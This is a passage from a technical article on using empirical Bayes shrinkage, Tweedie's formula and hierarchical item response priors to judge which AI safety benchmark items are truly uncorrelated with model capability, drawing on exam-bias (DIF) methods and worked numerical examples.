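$$\hat\lambda_j = \bar x + \left(1 - \frac{(n-3)\,s^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right)(x_j - \bar x)$$

With 2,000 items the factor in brackets is again 0.44. The original version replaces $n-3$ with $n-2$ and $\bar x$ with zero, so it shrinks the estimates towards zero. If the errors are independent and normal and there are at least four estimates (three for the original version), either version has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. The economist Eric Rasmusen explains that shrinking always reduces an estimator's variance, and that this reduction can outweigh the bias that shrinking adds.

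### Towards the mean or towards zero

For a capability screen, the shrinkage target matters more than the shrinkage method. When the mean loading $\mu$ is 0.30, shrinking towards the mean raises the low estimated loadings. Shrinking towards zero lowers them further, although they were already too low.

Many standard tools shrink estimates towards zero. A ridge penalty adds the squares of the coefficients to the quantity the fit minimises, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. A lasso penalty adds their absolute values instead. When the fit estimates each loading separately, the lasso moves each estimate a fixed distance towards zero, or to exactly zero if the estimate is closer than that. The table applies the keep band of ±0.10 to the running example after each kind of shrinkage. The ridge penalty corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the lasso's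 fixed distance is 0.17, one standard error.

| Correction | An estimate of 0.10 becomes | Items kept | Average corrected loading | Average true loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| James–Stein towards zero | 0.08 | 380 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Ridge | 0.04 | 730 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Lasso | 0 | 880 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Towards the mean | 0.21 | 44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The lasso gives about 530 items a loading of exactly zero, and their true loadings average 0.19.

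Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the right target. James–Stein shrinkage towards zero cuts the average squared error over all 2,000 items by about 20%, so a builder who tested it in a simulation would see an improvement. The gain comes from items with high estimates, which the screen drops anyway. (Shrinking towards the mean cuts the error by 56%.)

Shrinking estimated loadings toward zero makes items more likely to pass a capability screen, because the screen keeps items with small loadings. Zero is a sensible target when an analyst is looking for large effects, because shrinkage then makes those effects harder to find.

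### Keeping items by corrected loading or by probability

When the items have equal errors, shrinking towards the mean keeps them in the same order. Applying the ±0.10 band to the corrected loadings is therefore the same as applying a band of −0.61 to −0.15 to the raw estimates. A corrected loading of zero corresponds to a raw estimate of about −0.38. None of the 44 items that pass are among the original 300, because the plain screen rejected all 44 for a negative correlation with capability.

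If the items also load 0.4 on a common safety trait, the average score on the 44 items would correlate with capability at about −0.5 in the pool of 30 models used to select them. On new models the expected correlation is about 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the original 300 items. Stronger models in the pool would do visibly worse on the benchmark, so a builder would need some confidence in the method to publish it.

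A corrected loading near zero still doesn't establish that an item is flat. Each true loading scatters around its corrected value with a standard deviation $v = \sqrt{B}\,s$, which is 0.11 with 30 models. The probability that the item is truly flat is

$$P(|\lambda_j| \le 0.10 \mid x_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.10-\hat\lambda_j}{v}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.10-\hat\lambda_j}{v}\right)$$

which is one minus the local false discovery rate. A posterior keep rule keeps an item only if this probability exceeds some threshold. With 30 models it cannot exceed 63%, even for an item with a corrected loading of exactly zero. A threshold of 50% would keep about 32 items, of which 18 would be flat. The next table compares the rules for larger pools, with the share of truly flat items in brackets.

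| Models in the pool | Raw estimate within ±0.10 | Corrected loading within ±0.10 | At least 80% likely to be flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 (25%) | 44 (54%) | none |
| 100 | 232 (47%) | 117 (66%) | none |
| 300 | 197 (68%) | 153 (78%) | 76 (90%) |

With 100 models, the best possible item falls just short of 80%.

Which rule to use depends on what the builder wants to claim. The corrected mean is enough for a claim about the total score, because the total's covariance with capability is an average of loadings, in which the items' separate errors largely cancel. The builder needs the probabilities to claim that particular items are flat, or to let users build subscales from them.

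### When shrinkage removes the selection bias

If the prior and the error model are right, the true loadings of items with a given estimate average to the corrected loading, no matter how the builder uses the estimates to select items. The correction then removes the selection bias without a separate adjustment for the screen. A builder could keep the original 300 items and report their average corrected loading, 0.18, which is also their average true loading.

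Many statisticians find this suspicious. Philip Dawid drew attention to it in 1994, and Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates it with a simulated drug trial. Ten drugs have true effects drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each measurement adds an error with variance 4, so the shrinkage factor is 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one of the ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the highest measured effect. The slope of true effect on measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the highest-measured drugs, so a given measured effect predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

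Senn explains that a fully specified prior amounts to knowing the whole population of drugs. The other nine drugs are only a small sample from that population, so they add no information.

The result changes if the drugs belong to a chemical class whose average effect is unknown. In one of Senn's examples, the error variance is 0.5, the best drug has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. If the drugs' effects are independent, the estimate for the best one is 2. If there are 100 drugs and they all have the same true effect, his formula gives about 1.01. Both priors imply the same spread of effects for any single drug, so the analyst couldn't choose between them by looking at one drug.

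*Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025), which deals with published medical results, gives the same condition. The posterior corrects for selection if the distribution of true effects and the error model are both correct. A screen can violate this condition in several ways, some of which exam developers have already had to deal with.

### Empirical Bayes in tests for biased exam questions

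Exam developers refer to bias in an item as differential item functioning, or DIF. The Mantel–Haenszel statistic measures it by comparing the odds of a correct answer in two groups of test-takers with the same total score. The Educational Testing Service uses this statistic to sort items into three categories. According to Winsteps' software documentation page *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, category B begins at 0.43 logits, where the odds differ by a factor of about 1.5, and category C at 0.64 logits, a factor of about 1.9. Both categories also require statistical significance. All other items go in category A, "negligible", so an item can be placed there because too few people took it.

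Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach*, replaced the single label with probabilities. They assumed that the errors in the statistics and the true biases are both normally distributed. The posterior then gives the probability that an item belongs in each of five categories, since B and C each have two directions. A second calculation predicts which category the item would fall into if the exam were given again. This prediction would also be useful for a safety benchmark. In the running example, an item estimated at zero has only about a 27% chance of falling inside the keep band on a second pool of 30 models.

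The method was meant for small samples. *Application of an Empirical Bayes Enhancement of Mantel-Haenszel Differential Item Functioning Analysis* (Zwick and Thayer, 2002) reports that, in simulations of computerised exams, the method was about as stable with groups averaging 117 and 40 people as the ordinary statistic was with 240 in each group.

For exam developers, shrinking towards the mean is nearly the same as shrinking towards zero, because the average bias of their items is close to zero. They match test-takers on the total score of the same exam, so items that favour one group are roughly offset by items that favour the other. The capability loadings of safety items need not balance in this way. A builder who copied the method with a prior centred on zero, as exam data would suggest, would make the screen worse. With a standard deviation of 0.05, such a prior gives every item a 95%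 chance of being flat before the builder has tested any models.

Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000) later flagged items by expected loss in *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection*, weighting the loss from each kind of mistake by its posterior probability. Suppose that, in a screen, keeping a loaded item is $c$ times as bad as dropping a flat one. The builder should then keep an item only if its probability of being flat exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With 30 models, the highest such probability is 63%, so the builder keeps nothing if $c$ is above about 1.7. The threshold of 80% corresponds to a $c$ of 4.

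Casabianca and Lewis also offer an empirical Bayes version of their equivalence test, which is a precedent for keeping an item only when the posterior supports keeping it.

### Priors in item response models

A builder can shrink the loadings inside an item response model instead of correcting them afterwards. The capability score takes the place of the ability $\theta_m$, and the items' discriminations get a common distribution whose mean and variance the model estimates along with everything else:

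$$a_j \sim N(\mu_a, \tau_a^2)$$

This approach, called a hierarchical model, shrinks estimates towards the estimated mean $\mu_a$, as the four-step correction does, but it works directly on the passes and fails, so it also accounts for the number of responses. When 29 of 30 models pass an item, their responses provide almost no information about its discrimination, so the hierarchical model moves the estimate nearly all the way to $\mu_a$. If the prior mean were fixed at zero, the estimate would be near zero and the item would pass the screen.

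Published analyses of AI benchmarks use different priors because they have different aims. Rivera and colleagues recommend regularising discriminations as standard practice for samples of their size, and their log-normal prior pulls each one towards a typical positive value. In a capability screen, this would raise the estimated loadings of items that appear flat, which is appropriate if most loadings are positive. But the prior rules out negative values, so if stronger models really behave worse on an item, the fit would push its estimated loading towards zero, and the builder might keep the item as one of the flattest in the set.

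The prior matters most when the pool of models is small. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, applied the two-parameter model to results from 24 models on ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks in which models write, check and repair formal proofs. A positive target would suit ProofGrid discriminations, because better reasoners should do better on every task. With the spread of loadings in the running example, a pool of 24 models would give $B = 0.38$, so an item's corrected loading would depend more on the target than on the item's own results. Anyone using discriminations from a pool of that size to look for flat items would need to know which prior produced them.

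A fit that reports uncertainty may still omit the uncertainty in discrimination, which a screen needs. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds uncertainty to a neural network that estimates item parameters from 12 models and 29,309 items. It uses a Laplace approximation, which puts a normal distribution around the best estimate and makes it narrower when the fit worsens more sharply nearby. When both discrimination and difficulty could vary, the predicted probabilities on held-out responses were off by 0.18 to 0.26 on average, and ten times as much fitting data did not help. Fixing discrimination at its best estimate reduced the error to about 0.08, so Mandujano Reyes kept it fixed.

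That suits his main purpose, comparing models, but not a capability screen, where discrimination serves as the loading and its uncertainty determines how many kept items are false keeps. In his comparison, only 2 of the 66 pairs of models could be confidently ranked. The approximation usually uses a zero-centred prior on the weights in the network's last layer. If that prior also covers the layer's constant term, it implies shrinking discriminations toward zero. Otherwise, it implies shrinking them toward a value common to all items.

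Mandujano Reyes also selected items by how informative they were. Averaging over uncertainty in the items' difficulty beat using the best estimates in 8 of 10 comparisons, but neither method reliably beat choosing items at random. He attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same fitted model and was easy to recover from almost any set of items.

### If the true loadings aren't normally distributed

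The four-step correction uses only the mean and variance of the true loadings, and very different sets of items can share both. Each of the three populations in the table has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

| True loadings of the 2,000 items | Expected loading at an estimate of 0 | Chance that such an item is flat | Items with estimates below −0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.17 | 26% | 27 |
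| 400 items at 0, 1,600 at 0.375 | 0.10 | 74% | 48 |
| 1,000 items at 0.15, 1,000 at 0.45 | 0.16 | 0% | 19 |

The second population has a cluster of truly flat items, which could happen if some behaviours have nothing to do with capability. Assuming a normal distribution is then too pessimistic, since most items estimated at zero really are flat. The third population has no flat items, yet the normal correction would still put a few dozen corrected loadings within ±0.10. An item's probability of being flat is much more sensitive to the shape of the distribution than its expected loading is, which is an argument against rules that keep items by that posterior probability when the shape is unknown.

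Tweedie's formula does not assume a shape for the distribution of true loadings. It corrects an estimate by adding the error variance times the slope of the logarithm of the histogram of estimates. In the running example, about 15 items have estimates within 0.01 of −0.10, and about 48 have estimates within 0.01 of +0.10. The logarithm of the ratio of these counts is 1.18, which over a distance of 0.20 gives a slope of 5.9. Multiplying by the error variance of 0.0286 gives an expected loading of 0.17 for an item estimated at zero, the same answer as before. Chance variation in the two counts gives this expected loading a standard error of about 0.04. In practice, analysts fit a smooth curve through many bins. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists apply the formula to the measured effects of DNA variants, and contrasts it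 with conditional methods, which correct each variant without using the others.

Tweedie's formula would give the right expected loading for the second population, 0.10. It can do little to separate the first population from the third, because it estimates an average loading rather than a probability, and the two averages are nearly equal. It is also least reliable at very low estimates, where a builder would most want to use it. Only about three of the 2,000 items in the running example have estimates below −0.38, which is too few to measure the slope of the histogram there.

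To get probabilities, the builder must infer the distribution of true loadings from the histogram of estimates. Efron (2016), in *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates*, notes that methods which assume nothing about the distribution's shape converge very slowly as the number of cases grows. He recommends a flexible family of curves with a few adjustable parameters, which can give useful estimates from moderate samples. A builder could fit several such families and check whether the decisions about which items to keep change. If they do, the pool is too small to support those decisions.

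### Items that differ in kind or precision

Senn's chemical classes correspond to kinds of safety behaviour. Suppose half of the candidates are refusal items with a mean loading of 0.40, half are bias items with a mean of 0.20, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.11. The overall mean and standard deviation are still 0.30 and 0.15. A pooled correction moves every item estimated at zero to 0.17. Correcting each of these items toward the mean of its own kind gives 0.28 for a refusal item and 0.14 for a bias item.

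Under a corrected band of ±0.10, about 52 bias items and almost no refusal items would pass. This band is right for a builder who wants flat items, but the benchmark would no longer cover refusals.

Splitting the items further makes each group's mean less certain. The mean of a group of 20 items would have a standard error of about 0.04 from the items' separate errors alone. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* discusses the choice of comparison group under the name "relevance". A hierarchical model is a compromise that also shrinks the group means towards one another.

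The builder measures some items more precisely than others, so each item needs its own error variance $s_j^2$ and its own factor $B_j = \tau^2/(\tau^2+s_j^2)$. The item described earlier with one response per model had a standard error of 0.40 after correction for attenuation. Its factor is 0.12, so an estimate of zero becomes 0.26, and no ordinary estimate would shrink to a value inside the band. Shrinkage towards a positive mean therefore excludes badly measured items, which a plain screen favours. The builder has to correct for attenuation first. Otherwise the item's estimate is too low and its apparent error too small, and shrinkage only partly corrects the estimate.

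If the errors are larger than the builder thinks, all the corrections are too weak. In the earlier case where 30 related models carried as much information as 20 independent ones, the builder estimated $B$ as 0.57 when it should have been 0.34. An item with an estimated loading of zero would then get a corrected loading of 0.13 instead of 0.20.

### Shared error moves the target

Shrinkage does not correct error that all the items share. If every estimate is 0.07 too low, their average is too, so shrinking the estimates towards that average leaves every loading 0.07 too low. As with the raw estimates, neither comparing items nor adding candidates would reveal the problem.

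The corrected band is more sensitive to this than the plain one, because it selects from the thin tail of the distribution. Suppose again that every item loads 0.4 on a safety trait. If the trait's chance correlation with capability in the pool is one standard error below zero, about 230 items have corrected loadings within ±0.10. The builder would put their average loading at 0.05, but it is really 0.12. If the chance correlation is one standard error above zero, only about nine items pass. (These figures assume that the builder subtracts only the unshared part of the error variance in step 2, since the shared part adds nothing to the spread between items.)

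A builder can at least include the uncertainty in $\mu$. Doing so raises each item's posterior standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.13 and lowers the highest possible probability that an item is flat from 63% to 56%.

Reducing the shared error requires results from other models. *Using Past Data to Enhance Small-Scale DIF Estimation* (Sinharay, Dorans and colleagues, 2006) proposed taking the prior from past data on similar items when an exam has few test-takers. A benchmark builder could likewise estimate $\mu$ from safety items that other researchers had run on other models. Averaging over four separate pools of 30 would halve the shared error, to about 0.04. The builder could then estimate the shift as that average minus the present pool's average, and add it back to every loading. But this assumes that the new candidate items are like the old ones. If the builder had written better items,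 with a truly lower average loading, the correction would treat the improvement as shared error and remove it.
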